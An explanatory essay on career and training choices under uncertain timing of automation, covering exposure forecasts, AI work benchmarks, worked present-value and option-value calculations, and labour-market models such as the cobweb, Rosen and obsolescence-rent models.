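# How people choose careers and training when they expect automation but cannot time it

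## The decision and why the date of automation matters

Choosing an occupation usually means paying for training first and collecting the return over several decades. When people expect machines to take over an occupation, that return depends on when employers will stop needing many new workers, which nobody knows. Researchers study how students, workers, schools and governments respond to forecasts of automation, and whether they respond too strongly or too weakly. For most of the twentieth century, the question concerned factory and clerical work. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it has also concerned occupations that people enter with a university degree.

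An 18-year-old deciding in late 2026 whether to start a four-year computing degree the following autumn would graduate in 2031 and could work into the 2070s. If the work disappears, she cannot recover her tuition or the wages she gave up while studying. If employers stop hiring junior programmers in 2030, she will have trained for a field she cannot enter. If they stop in 2050, she will have had nineteen years of a programmer's pay, and the degree was probably worth the money. The student, the course and the eventual fate of the occupation are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the date alone.

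Her loss also depends on what the course teaches. Specific skills pay in one occupation and lose most of their value if it disappears, but general skills keep their value across many occupations. In a computing degree, fluency in particular programming tools is mostly specific, while statistics and the habit of breaking a large problem into small ones are mostly general. The larger the share of general skills, the less she loses if automation comes early.

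### Two ways to get the timing wrong

The student can make the mistake of avoiding a field that lasts or entering one that does not. Both are mistiming, meaning a training choice that turns out to be too early or too late once the date of automation is known.

If she avoids a field that lasts, she loses the difference between what she would have earned there and what her second choice pays, for every year the field continues. At $15,000 a year over twenty years, that is $300,000 before discounting. She may never find out, because nobody records what she would have earned. If she enters a field that does not last, she loses the tuition, the wages she gave up while training and the value of her specific skills, and she often has to retrain with fewer working years left to recover the cost. This loss is easier to see, because unemployment figures include graduates whose field has disappeared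 but not people who needlessly settled for work they like less. A 45-year-old programmer could make the same two mistakes, with less tuition at stake but more experience to lose.

A choice can turn out badly and still have been reasonable. People overreact when they avoid or leave a field more than the information available at the time justified, and underreact when they do so less than it justified. As an invented example, suppose the best evidence in 2026 gave a 40 percent chance that programming collapses early in her career. A collapse would cost her $200,000 if she had trained for programming, and choosing nursing instead would cost her $60,000 if programming survived. Entering programming then carries an expected loss of $80,000 (0.4 × 200,000), and staying out an expected loss of $36,000 (0.6 × 60,000). On money alone she should stay out, even though there is a 60 percent chance that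 programming survives and she would have been better off entering it. If the chance of collapse were 5 percent, the expected losses would be $10,000 for entering and $57,000 for staying out. Staying out would then be an overreaction, even if programming did later collapse.

A failed forecast does not prove that the people who followed it overreacted, even though several past forecasts led students to choices that turned out badly. Showing overreaction would require evidence of how likely the predicted decline looked at the time, how much it would have cost them, and what the alternatives paid.

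### What the forecasts offer

A student who looks for that kind of evidence will find many scores. The best known date from September 2013, when Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated a "probability of computerisation" for 702 US occupations and judged about 47 percent of US employment to be at risk. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and described each using nine variables from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from the variables and applied it to all 702 occupations.

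The researchers trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. It scored almost 0.9, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. But the test measured agreement with their own labels. *The Future of Employment* says the true answer for an occupation becomes known only after its computerisation, "at some indeterminate point in the future".

Frey and Osborne were more careful about dates than one would think from the 47 percent figure alone. That figure covers occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, which they considered automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They suggested that readers could take the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the most probable occupations automated first. They did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, because that also depends on wages, the price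 of machines, regulation and public acceptance. They also declined to predict how long the remaining engineering problems would take, and recalled that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

A person choosing a course needs something closer to the automation hazard, which is the chance per year that automation sharply cuts demand for an occupation, given that it has not yet done so. The 2013 probabilities cannot be converted into hazards without assuming a time period, and the length of that period would matter a good deal to a student halfway through a degree. Frey and Osborne gave computer programmers a probability of 48 percent. Spread evenly over ten years, that is a hazard of about 6.3 percent a year and a 28 percent chance of a sharp drop in demand within five years. Spread over twenty years, the hazard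 is 3.2 percent and the five-year chance is 15 percent.

Most newer work measures AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not say whether jobs will be lost, or when. It is also a less settled quantity than the decimal places imply. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six published models, Frey and Osborne's among them, and added a seventh of their own. They found that the models "do not rank jobs similarly". The two occupations at the top of each list give an idea of the disagreement. (They list no top two for one of the seven, which measures observed use of Anthropic's Claude and correlates at 0.89 with their own.)

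| How the model scores occupations | Year | Two most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels, extended by a classifier | 2013, in a journal 2017 | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |
| Crowd workers judge whether work activities suit machine learning | 2018 | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| Overlap between the wording of AI patents and of job tasks | 2020 | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
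| Crowd workers match AI applications to human abilities | 2021 | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner |
| GPT-4 rates how fully a language model could do each task | 2024 | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
| Recorded use of Claude and ChatGPT | 2026 | Data warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A patent-based score picks up hardware because inventors patent hardware and seldom patent uses of a chatbot. But models that claim to measure the same thing, a share of tasks, also differ. Averaged across occupations, the share is 32 percent when GPT-4 judges what a language model could do, and 8 percent when researchers count what Claude was handling in late 2025. Steele and Cruz arrive at 24 percent, on the stated assumptions that the tasks people most often bring to Claude are 80 percent automatable and that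 tasks with no recorded use are 5 percent automatable. Models also use different thresholds. One 2024 model in Steele and Cruz's comparison set the threshold at AI halving the time a task takes. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which experienced workers grade AI output, included tasks where AI could save at least 10 percent of the time, so it covered a wider range of work.

The ranking of jobs by exposure to automation has reversed, which makes career advice awkward. On the 2013 scores, low-paid jobs were the vulnerable ones. In the four newest of the six models that Steele and Cruz compared with salaries, exposure rises with pay. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a similar reversal for job satisfaction. Occupations exposed on the 2013 scores are clearly less satisfying than others, while those exposed on a newer measure are, if anything,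 slightly more satisfying.

A school-leaver reading the 2013 appendix would have seen a 4.2 percent probability of automation for developers of applications software and 13 percent for developers of systems software, against 35 percent for plumbers, 68 percent for dental hygienists and 72 percent for carpenters. Steele and Cruz average the five newer models in their main comparison and place most computing jobs above the median for exposure. The level of training with the largest share of well-paid, low-exposure jobs is now the one between school and a bachelor's degree. Their examples at that level include plumbers, carpenters and dental hygienists.

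Averaging the scores produces a steadier ranking, which is a reasonable starting point for a student comparing occupations. The average cannot show when a job will be automated, because none of the underlying scores includes a date. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) notes that Germany's Job-Futuromat, which rates about 4,000 occupations, scores tax clerks as 100 percent automatable "with the current technology". Even from this maximum score, a trainee tax clerk could not tell whether the job will last two more years or twenty.

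Nor does high exposure have to mean fewer jobs. Steele and Cruz illustrate this with a standard production function for a firm that makes reports from technology *A* and human work *H*:

Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the number of reports, α is the weight on technology, and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). A higher elasticity means one input can replace the other more easily. When α is one half, ten units of each input yield ten reports. If AI then doubles the effectiveness of the technology, the same staff produce 13.3 reports when people and machines are hard to swap (an elasticity of 0.5) and 14.8 when they are easy to swap (an elasticity of 5).

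How many staff the firm keeps depends on how many reports customers want. If they still want ten, the equation implies that the firm needs 6.7 units of human work in the hard-to-swap case and 1.8 in the easy-to-swap case. If cheaper reports bring in a third more orders, the hard-to-swap firm keeps all its staff, while the easy-to-swap firm still cuts some. An exposure score doesn't account for the elasticity or the customers' response, and both can change during a career.

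### How uncertain the date is in late 2026

Direct tests of what AI can do might be expected to narrow the range of dates. Two current results pull it in opposite directions.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent and the worst 0.8 percent (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8 percent, helped by better software around the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had scored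 41.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for its immediate predecessor and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is a rise of almost 39 percentage points in about thirteen months. At half that pace, a straight line would reach 100 percent in early 2030, during our student's third year. A straight line is a crude forecast, and the last projects may be much harder than the first, but a date before her graduation is plausible on this evidence.

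The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment. It gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standard it applies to people. In October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65 percent on the marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, met the employee standard.

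The two results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a deliverable, whereas Epoch's tasks require the model to find out much of what an employee would already know. Whether a junior programmer's job is more like the freelance projects or Epoch's tasks is a matter of judgement, and the answer changes the estimated date of automation by years. Employers may also need fewer people well before any model meets Epoch's standard, if one experienced employee can check and finish the models' work.

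People close to the technology expect automation sooner than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares survey answers from US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Part of that gap must come from differences between their jobs. But the groups also disagree on a question that doesn't depend on the respondent's job, with 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of US adults expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's employees are well informed because they see new models early, but they are hardly independent because they have a stake in the company's success. At Epoch, AI had failed at every one of a senior researcher's tasks, but the researcher still forecast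 that this would change by the end of the decade.

The people who do the hiring expect a much smaller effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent on average, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' average could hide a collapse in one occupation, and they answered before the autumn's models existed. The executives and Anthropic's staff could also both be right, if AI becomes able to do the work by 2030 and firms take another ten years to reorganise around it. The student would then graduate into a field that is still hiring, with perhaps nine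 years to earn back the cost of her degree.

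## What an uncertain date does to the value of training

Whether nine years of work would repay the student's degree depends on what the degree costs, how much it adds to her pay and how she values later income compared with money now. Economists treat training as an investment, and they can include the chance of automation in the same calculation as the tuition.

Suppose a student takes a course that lasts *T* years and costs *C* in tuition and lost wages, valued at the start of the course. After graduating, she earns *p* a year more than her fallback occupation pays, for up to *N* years. Automation ends this premium at a random time, with hazard *h*. She discounts future money at a rate of *r* a year.

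She receives the premium due *t* years from now only if automation has not arrived by then, which has probability e^(−ht). Discounting multiplies the payment by e^(−rt). The two factors combine into e^(−(r+h)t), and adding up the payments from graduation to retirement gives the value of the course:

V = p/(r + h) × [e^(−(r+h)T) − e^(−(r+h)(T+N))] − C

A student should add the hazard, the yearly chance that automation ends the occupation, to her discount rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent and a hazard of 6 percent, she should value the degree as if the occupation were safe and the discount rate were 10 percent. Hogan and Walker (2005) make the same adjustment in *Education Choice under Uncertainty* for a working life that ends at a random date.

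The assumptions are strong. The hazard stays constant and applies during the course as well as after it. The premium is steady until automation comes, then drops to zero at once. The student finishes the course whatever happens and cares only about her average financial outcome. Her choice does not affect wages, although the same choice made by thousands of students would.

### A worked example

Suppose a four-year degree costs $100,000 and adds $20,000 a year to a graduate's pay for up to 40 years. A 4 percent discount rate is plausible, since Bhuller, Eisenhauer and Mendel (2022), in *Sequential Choices, Option Values, and the Returns to Education*, estimated a rate of about 4 percent from the schooling and work histories of Norwegians born between 1955 and 1960. At that rate, and with no risk of automation, the extra pay is worth $340,000 today and the degree is worth $240,000 after costs.

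The degree breaks even at a hazard of about 8.2 percent a year, which means the occupation collapses after about 12 years on average. At that hazard, there is a 28 percent chance that the occupation collapses before she graduates.

The degree is worth roughly $25,000 after costs if Frey and Osborne's 48 percent chance of automation for computer programmers is spread over ten years, and roughly $95,000 if it is spread over twenty.

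A two-year course with half the degree's premium and half its cost, followed by up to 42 years of work, breaks even at a hazard of about 10.8 percent, or an average wait of about 9 years. That is higher than the degree's break-even hazard because the course starts paying earlier. The course is worth more than the degree above a hazard of about 6.1 percent, well below the level at which the degree becomes a loss.

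If she knew that the collapse would come in exactly 12.2 years, the average wait at the degree's break-even hazard, the premiums would be worth about $119,000, compared with $100,000 when the date is random. Discounting causes the gap. A premium five years away is worth $16,400 today and one thirty years away only $6,000, so the extra years she gains from a late collapse do not make up for the earlier years she loses to an early one. Without discounting, the premiums would be worth slightly more with a random date ($169,000 against $164,000), because a collapse in her first year of study would lose her no more premiums than one on graduation day.

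Knowing the date would also let her choose better. She would enrol if the collapse were more than 10.7 years away, which would give her more than 6.7 years of work after graduation. On these numbers, nine years of work is enough. At the break-even hazard, there is a 58 percent chance that the collapse comes too early to justify enrolling. Learning the date in advance would be worth about $44,000 to her on average.

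People seem to train less when they expect fewer years to use the training. The cleanest evidence comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that disables people and shortens their lives. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compares people who started with the same risk of the disease. Those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and job training than those who did not. A 10 percent shorter life expectancy went with roughly 10 percent less college attendance (an elasticity of about 1.0).

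CNN (2016) reported from the same research that people who chose not to take the genetic test lived as if they did not have the disease, and pursued more education and training than those who knew they had it. The formula implies that an untested person should still train somewhat less than someone who knows they don't have the disease. But people choose whether to take the test, so part of the reported difference may come from the two groups already being different.

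### Age and the length of the course

An older student has fewer years to earn the premium. In the table, everyone is assumed to stop work at 62 and pay the same price for a course.

| Age at start | Four-year course: value with no automation | Four-year course: break-even hazard | Two-year course: value with no automation | Two-year course: break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $240,000 | 8.2% | $138,000 | 10.8% |
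| 30 | $187,000 | 8.0% | $111,000 | 10.7% |
| 40 | $119,000 | 7.1% | $77,000 | 10.2% |
| 50 | $17,000 | 2.0% | $26,000 | 6.6% |

The degree is worth half as much to a 40-year-old as to an 18-year-old, but the break-even hazard is almost the same for both. At a hazard of 8 percent, few occupations would last into the younger student's fifties, so that student could not count on the extra working years. By 50, retirement is close enough to matter a great deal, and the short course is much safer than the degree.

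The cost of a course usually rises with age because experienced workers give up higher wages to study. If the degree costs a 40-year-old $150,000, the break-even hazard falls from 7.1 to 3.3 percent. In mid-career, the lost wages can matter more than having fewer working years left.

### When it pays to keep a choice open

So far we have assumed that the student makes a single, final decision. In practice she can wait, change course or drop out. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

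If she knew the hazard and it were constant, she would gain nothing by waiting. A year later, the occupation would either have collapsed or be as likely to collapse as before, and her career would be a year shorter. Waiting can help only if she is unsure of the hazard and expects to learn something about it.

Suppose automation is either slow, with a hazard of 2 percent, or fast, with a hazard of 20 percent. The degree gains her $138,000 if automation is slow and loses her $68,000 if it is fast. Assume, generously, that she will know which it is after one year of news, and that a quarter of the degree's cost falls in the first year. Her choices compare as follows.

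| Choice | Value if slow and fast are equally likely | Value if slow is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to all four years now | $35,000 | $118,000 |
| Enrol now, quit after a year if the news is bad | $57,000 | $123,000 |
| Work for a year, then enrol if the news is good | $64,000 | $116,000 |
| Enrol now in general courses that count in full towards another degree | $70,000 | $126,000 |

Waiting is better than committing if slow and fast automation are equally likely, but it is the worst of the four options if slow automation is very likely. Compared with committing, waiting costs her about $9,000 if automation is slow and saves her $68,000 if it is fast, so committing is better once she is about 88 percent sure that automation will be slow.

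The general first year is the best option in this example because all of it is assumed to remain useful in whatever she studies next. With even odds, it is better than waiting only if at least $14,000 of its $25,000 cost goes toward training that remains useful.

A year of waiting probably won't settle the question. In this example, she should enrol as long as she thinks slow automation is at least one-third likely. If a year of mixed evidence lowers her estimate from 50 to 40 percent, she should still enrol, and waiting has gained her only the chance to see whether the collapse comes that year, which is worth about $2,500 after the cost of the delay. The test results from late 2026 are mixed in this way.

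A degree that leads to more than one occupation protects her without requiring her to wait. Suppose two occupations each pay the $20,000 premium, each has a hazard of 8.2 percent, and she can move between them at no cost. If they collapse independently, the premiums are worth about $157,000, compared with $100,000 for a single occupation. She would break even on such a degree with a premium of only $12,800. If the same advance in AI ends both occupations at once, the second adds no value.

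### Two theories of the irreversible step

The general theory is based on options in finance, which give the holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Jacobs (2007), in *Real options and human capital investment*, treats enrolment as irreversible because nobody can sell a degree to recover the tuition and lost wages. In the model, a risk-neutral person either enrols now or works for a year, after which the return to education has permanently risen or fallen.

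If a degree returns about 4 percent of its cost each year, even a small chance of bad news makes waiting attractive. Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent and there is a 10 percent chance that the return vanishes, with no taxes and the return otherwise unchanged. Under Jacobs's equations, a student who has to decide at once should enrol if the degree pays at least 4.3 percent of its cost each year, while a student who can wait should enrol immediately only if it pays at least 13.5 percent. Under what is known as the bad news principle, only the probability and size of the bad outcome affect this second threshold. A bigger possible gain doesn't change it, because a student who waits can still enrol and collect that gain.

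Jacobs notes that the assumption that all uncertainty is resolved within a year fits uncertainty about one's own ability better than uncertainty about the labour market. The 13.5 percent figure is therefore too high for automation. Most school-leavers who go on to higher education do so straight away. This is consistent with the theory if their returns are high enough to justify giving up the option to wait.

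Hogan and Walker reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they treat leaving education as the irreversible step. A student in their model watches the wage she could earn rise and fall, and leaves when it is high enough. More risk keeps her in education longer, since she can stay while wages are low and still leave when they are high. Jacobs objects that people can return to education later, and that the result depends on students enjoying their studies.

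Hogan and Walker answer the first objection by arguing that any cost of returning to education preserves some of the effect, and Bhuller and colleagues found a very high cost of re-enrolling in Norway. The second objection is harder to answer, because without a benefit from being in education, everyone in the model would leave at once.

For automation, the two theories conflict less than they seem to. In Hogan and Walker's model, risk lengthens schooling because the wage can rise as well as fall. A risk that can only end the premium acts like a higher discount rate, which in their model makes students leave school earlier. A student who expects machines to take over her field therefore has little reason to train further in it.

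It is less clear that students weigh risk in the way either theory requires. *Is earnings uncertainty relevant for educational choice?* (2014), a study of students in China, found that the average of the earnings they expected affected their plans to continue studying as theory predicts, but the spread did not.

### How much flexibility is worth

The best-known estimate for college comes from *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment* (Stange 2012), which uses records of 2,055 American men who finished high school around 1992. Stange fitted a model in which students learn about their ability from their grades and decide each year whether to continue. He then simulated what the same students would do if they had to commit to an amount of college before enrolling.

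Being able to decide each year whether to stay in college was worth $14,900 on average in 1992 dollars, or 14 percent of the total value of the opportunity to attend. That share ranged from 12 to 19 percent in other versions of the model. The option was worth up to $25,000 to students of moderate ability, who were the least sure whether college would suit them, and almost nothing to the weakest students. About 60 percent of its value came from what students learned in the first year.

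These students were learning about their own abilities and tastes and about the jobs on offer to them, and no occupation disappears in the model. Stange also leaves out the value of changing majors, the option a student worried about one occupation would most want. But the model also does not let people return to college after starting work, which Stange warns may push the estimate up. The 14 percent therefore indicates what flexibility is worth in ordinary times and cannot simply be applied to automation.

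Bhuller and colleagues used a broader measure: the part of a school year's value that comes from being able to continue afterwards, including progress towards a diploma the student expected all along. It reached about 7 percent in the eleventh year of the academic track and fell to almost nothing by the end of college. Although this value was modest on average, 82 percent of high-ability students would not have taken the eleventh year if they could not have continued their education afterwards.

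In their model, which assumes that everyone knew the true odds, about 10 percent of people still ended up with a negative return from the track they chose.

Cheap first steps are one way to provide this flexibility. *Option Value and Transitions in a Model of Postsecondary Education* treats academic two-year colleges as a stepping stone to more demanding institutions, and estimates that abolishing them would reduce total enrolment by 6 percent. *College Attrition and the Dynamics of Information Revelation* (Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the graduation rate would rise by 4.4 percentage points if students had full information about their ability and productivity from the start.

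### If automation is partial or reaches the fallback too

The assumption that the premium falls to zero matters more than any other in the worked example. If it falls to $6,000 a year instead, the degree pays for itself at any hazard, because even a fall on the first day of the course would leave her with premiums worth $102,000. Partial automation is therefore a much smaller threat than the basic formula implies, provided she can still get into the occupation. If employers keep their experienced programmers but stop hiring juniors, she would earn no premium even though the occupation is only partly automated.

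Pay may also rise before it falls, because people who work well with AI become more productive. If the premium grows by 3 percent a year from today until the collapse, the break-even hazard rises by 3 percentage points, from 8.2 to 11.2 percent, and if it shrinks by 3 percent a year, the break-even hazard drops to 5.2 percent.

A student who looks up current salaries and assumes they will last ignores both possibilities. *Training for Obsolescence* (2025) describes an education planner who makes the same mistake by valuing each skill at the wage it earned at some initial level of AI. Improvements in AI also make one of the skills easier to teach, so the planner sees a growing advantage in teaching that skill, regardless of how its pay has changed.

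Training becomes more valuable if automation lowers pay in the fallback occupation, so a risky degree can be a good choice when the work she would otherwise do is even riskier. The premium is the difference between the two wages. If the fallback's pay drops by $10,000 a year and pay in the occupation she trains for does not, the premium rises to $30,000. At the 8.2 percent hazard, the premiums are then worth $150,000, and she gives up less in wages while she studies.

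If both occupations collapse together, the value of the degree doesn't change, because she would have lost the fallback wage with or without it. But she is much poorer, and may have a student loan to repay. *The Option Value of Human Capital* finds that American graduates are partly protected from low earnings because they can take jobs that do not require a degree. A student counting on such a job has to consider whether AI could do it too. If she has debts and no savings, she may sensibly accept a lower average return for a smaller chance of losing both occupations.

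## What happens to a whole occupation when decline is expected

If many students avoid an occupation because they expect automation, employers have fewer graduates to hire and must pay them more, at least until the work is automated. So students have to guess both when automation will come and what other students will do. Economists disagree about how well students do this, and much of the disagreement has been about engineers.

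### Students who follow today's pay

In the 1970s the American economist Richard Freeman argued that the market for new engineers swings between shortage and glut because students choose their field based on current pay. Training an engineer takes at least four years, so when employers suddenly need more engineers, they bid up starting pay. The high pay attracts many students, and by the time they graduate there are too many engineers. Pay then falls, fewer school-leavers choose engineering, and another shortage follows. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the shape it traces on a supply and demand diagram. According to Kuehn and Salzman, engineering is prone to this cycle because the curriculum is demanding and rigid and because firms cannot easily find substitutes for engineering skills.

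A simplified version needs only two equations:

S(t) = a + b × W(t)

W(t) = c − d × S(t − 4)

Here *S(t)* is the number of students who start the course in year *t*, and *W(t)* is starting pay that year. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts *b* more students, and each extra graduate lowers pay by *d* thousand dollars. The constants *a* and *c* cover everything else that affects enrollment and pay, and every student graduates after four years. Substituting for pay gives S(t) = a + bc − bd × S(t − 4). If one class is larger than normal, the class four years later is smaller than normal by *bd* times the excess. The swings die out if *bd* is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1.

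Suppose $1,000 more in pay attracts 40 more students and each extra graduate lowers pay by $20, so *bd* is 0.8. In a year when pay is $5,000 above normal, 200 extra students enrol. When they graduate four years later, pay falls to $4,000 below normal and 160 fewer students than normal enrol. Four years after that, pay is $3,200 above normal. If each extra graduate lowered pay by $30, *bd* would be 1.2 and the swings would grow, from $5,000 above normal to $6,000 below and then $7,200 above.

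Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* used fuller versions of both equations, which Syverson (1988) sets out in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*. In these versions, enrolment also depends on pay in other professions and on the previous year's enrolment, and starting pay also depends on research spending and the output of durable goods. Including the previous year's enrolment makes students respond gradually, which steadies the market. If half of each year's enrolment carries over to the next, the swings die out as long as *bd*, calculated using the full long-run response to pay, is below about 1.36.

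In the first version of Freeman's model, published in 1971, each equation accounted for roughly 90 percent of the variation from 1948 to 1967. First-year engineering enrolment fell to about 30,000 after 1948, climbed to 80,000 during the 1950s, dipped and recovered in the 1960s, slumped in the early 1970s and then rose until 1982. Syverson extended the analysis to 1986 and found that population did not explain these swings, because enrolment often fell while the number of 18-year-olds was rising.

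The close fit doesn't prove that students were short-sighted. Research spending, about half of it federal, rose, fell and rose again over those decades, so students who judged each change correctly would also have produced swings. Syverson points out that a large graduating class doesn't cause a glut if demand keeps growing fast enough to absorb it.

Freeman made a similar argument about lawyers, with less success. In a 1977 study that Syverson reviews, Pashigian concluded that the cobweb did not describe the market for lawyers. The number of lawyers adjusted very slowly, and shortages and surpluses lasted too long to fit a cycle set by the length of a law degree.

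If students behave as in the cobweb model, forecasts of automation have no effect on them. Suppose that in the example with a *bd* of 0.8, a new machine permanently lowers what employers will pay for any given number of graduates by $10,000. Students enrol as before until that happens. Then 400 fewer enrol each year until the first of these smaller classes graduates, although enrolment eventually settles only 222 below its old level. When that class graduates, pay is only $2,000 below its old level, compared with $5,600 below in the long run, and enrolment jumps again.

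So these students react too little before the shock and too much after it. The later reaction is excessive even without hindsight, because anyone could have foreseen from the shrinking classes that graduates would soon be scarce.

### The reply that students look ahead

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrolment is "remarkably sensitive to career prospects" but that students use at least some foresight in judging those prospects. In their model, a student compares the pay she expects as an engineer, from graduation onwards, with what other careers offer. The value of enrolling in year *t* on a course that lasts *k* years is

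V(t) = β^k × [w(t + k) + β × w(t + k + 1) + β² × w(t + k + 2) + …]

where each *w* is the pay she now expects for that year and β is the weight she gives to a dollar one year later. Today's pay matters only as a clue to these later amounts. A rise that everyone expects to fade should therefore attract few students, especially to a long course.

QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model* solves the model numerically with a discount rate of 5 percent. Suppose demand jumps and the effect on pay then fades by 20 percent a year. Ignoring newcomers' effect on pay, the boom is worth 34 percent as much to someone starting a four-year course as to someone already qualified. For a ten-year course, the figure is 7 percent. If the effect fades by 80 percent a year, the boom is worth almost nothing even to someone starting a four-year course. A student in the cobweb model would respond equally in all three cases.

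Ryoo and Rosen estimated their model on American data. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an earlier version, they tried assuming that students rely on estimates of future pay, past pay, a mixture of both, or current pay alone, which would produce a cobweb. They concluded that students look ahead. In the solved model, fewer freshmen enter engineering when many students are already enrolled, because the freshmen expect to compete with them for jobs. Students who relied on current pay alone would respond only after the larger classes had graduated and lowered pay.

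A glut after a boom does not show whether students had foresight. In QuantEcon's model, every student has foresight, yet if pay falls steeply as the number of engineers grows, a rise in demand first raises enrolment and then pushes it below normal. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* (Majumdar and Shimmotsu, 2006) found much the same for scientists in Canada. With rational expectations, a one-time increase in research funding raises the number of science graduates and then leaves it below normal for a long time. After a permanent increase, the market moves smoothly most of the way to its new level in two to eight years, plus four years of training.

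The evidence for foresight is also limited because it comes from totals for the whole profession, in which current pay and future prospects often move together. Students on longer courses may rely more on present conditions. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that enrolment on biomedical PhD programmes follows market conditions at the time students enrol, and follows the supply of government-funded places especially closely. This could be short-sightedness, or it could be a reasonable guess by people who have no better way to predict the market in seven years' time.

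Immigration can also hide short-sighted career choices. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) notes that since the United States expanded temporary skilled visas in 1990, employers have been able to adjust the number of engineers within about a year. Cycles have become faster and pay moves less, whatever students expect.

The National Academies raise the most serious limit for automation. Turning points are much harder to forecast than trends, and because data arrive late, analysts identify them only years afterwards. Engineering students may have been good at judging whether a research boom would continue, but guessing when an occupation will collapse is a different skill.

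### When nobody knows the date of decline

*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models an occupation in which everyone knows that demand will one day fall for good, but nobody knows when. Its motivating example is truck driving and the arrival of self-driving trucks. Workers in such an occupation receive an obsolescence rent, the extra pay needed to draw people into work that may soon lose its value.

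The student considering a $100,000 degree shows how large the rent might be. At a 4 percent discount rate, she would break even in a safe occupation if the degree added about $5,900 a year to her pay. With an automation hazard of 3 percent a year, she would need about $9,900, so the rent is $4,000 a year. With a hazard of 6 percent, she would need $15,200. If enough students make this calculation, employers have to pay the rent or manage with fewer workers, and in the model they do some of each.

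Everyone in the model works for two periods, once young and once old. At first, assume that people choose an occupation when young and cannot leave it. They differ in how much they dislike the work, and θ measures that dislike in the same units as pay. Pay elsewhere is set to zero for convenience. A young person enters the occupation if

(w₁ − θ) + δ × (w₂ − θ) > 0

where *w₁* is pay now, *w₂* is the pay she expects when old, and δ is the weight she gives to the later period.

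The occupation passes through three stages. In the first, no one sees a threat, and people expect next period's pay (*w₂*) to equal today's (*w₁*). In the second, which Cavounidis and colleagues call "anticipatory dread", demand is still as strong as before but has a chance λ of falling by the next period. Expected pay is therefore (1 − λ) times today's pay plus λ times the pay just after the fall. In the third, the aftermath, demand has fallen and people expect it to stay down.

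Pay must rise in the threat stage, even though employers want exactly as many workers as before. If it did not, young people would expect to earn less over a career than before the threat, so fewer would enter the occupation. With fewer workers and the same demand, employers would have to pay more. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that steady-state pay is highest under threat and lowest in the aftermath, while employment falls at each stage.

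They also prove that pay just after the shock falls below its eventual level, because older workers cannot leave the occupation and it is temporarily overcrowded.

A numerical example shows roughly how large the effects are. Pay is 1 − 0.4x before the shock and 0.5 − 0.25x after it, where *x* is the number of people employed. One unit of young people arrives each period, with dislike spread evenly between 0 and 1. The weight δ is 0.8 and the hazard λ is 0.3 per period. Without a threat, young people enter whenever their dislike is less than the pay, so the number of entrants, *y*, equals the pay. The young and the old are equally numerous, so x = 2y. Entry therefore satisfies y = 1 − 0.8y, which gives y = 0.556. Solving the other stages similarly gives the following results.

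| Stage | Young workers | Older workers | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.556 | 0.556 | 1.111 | 0.556 |
| Threat expected | 0.535 | 0.535 | 1.069 | 0.572 |
| Just after the shock | 0.311 | 0.535 | 0.845 | 0.289 |
| Settled aftermath | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The threat raises pay by 3 percent and lowers employment by almost 4 percent before any jobs are automated. These changes are small, given that automation would eliminate 40 percent of jobs. One reason is that a hazard of 0.3 per period is only about 1.8 percent a year if each period is 20 years. Another is that many people in the example like the work enough to enter anyway.

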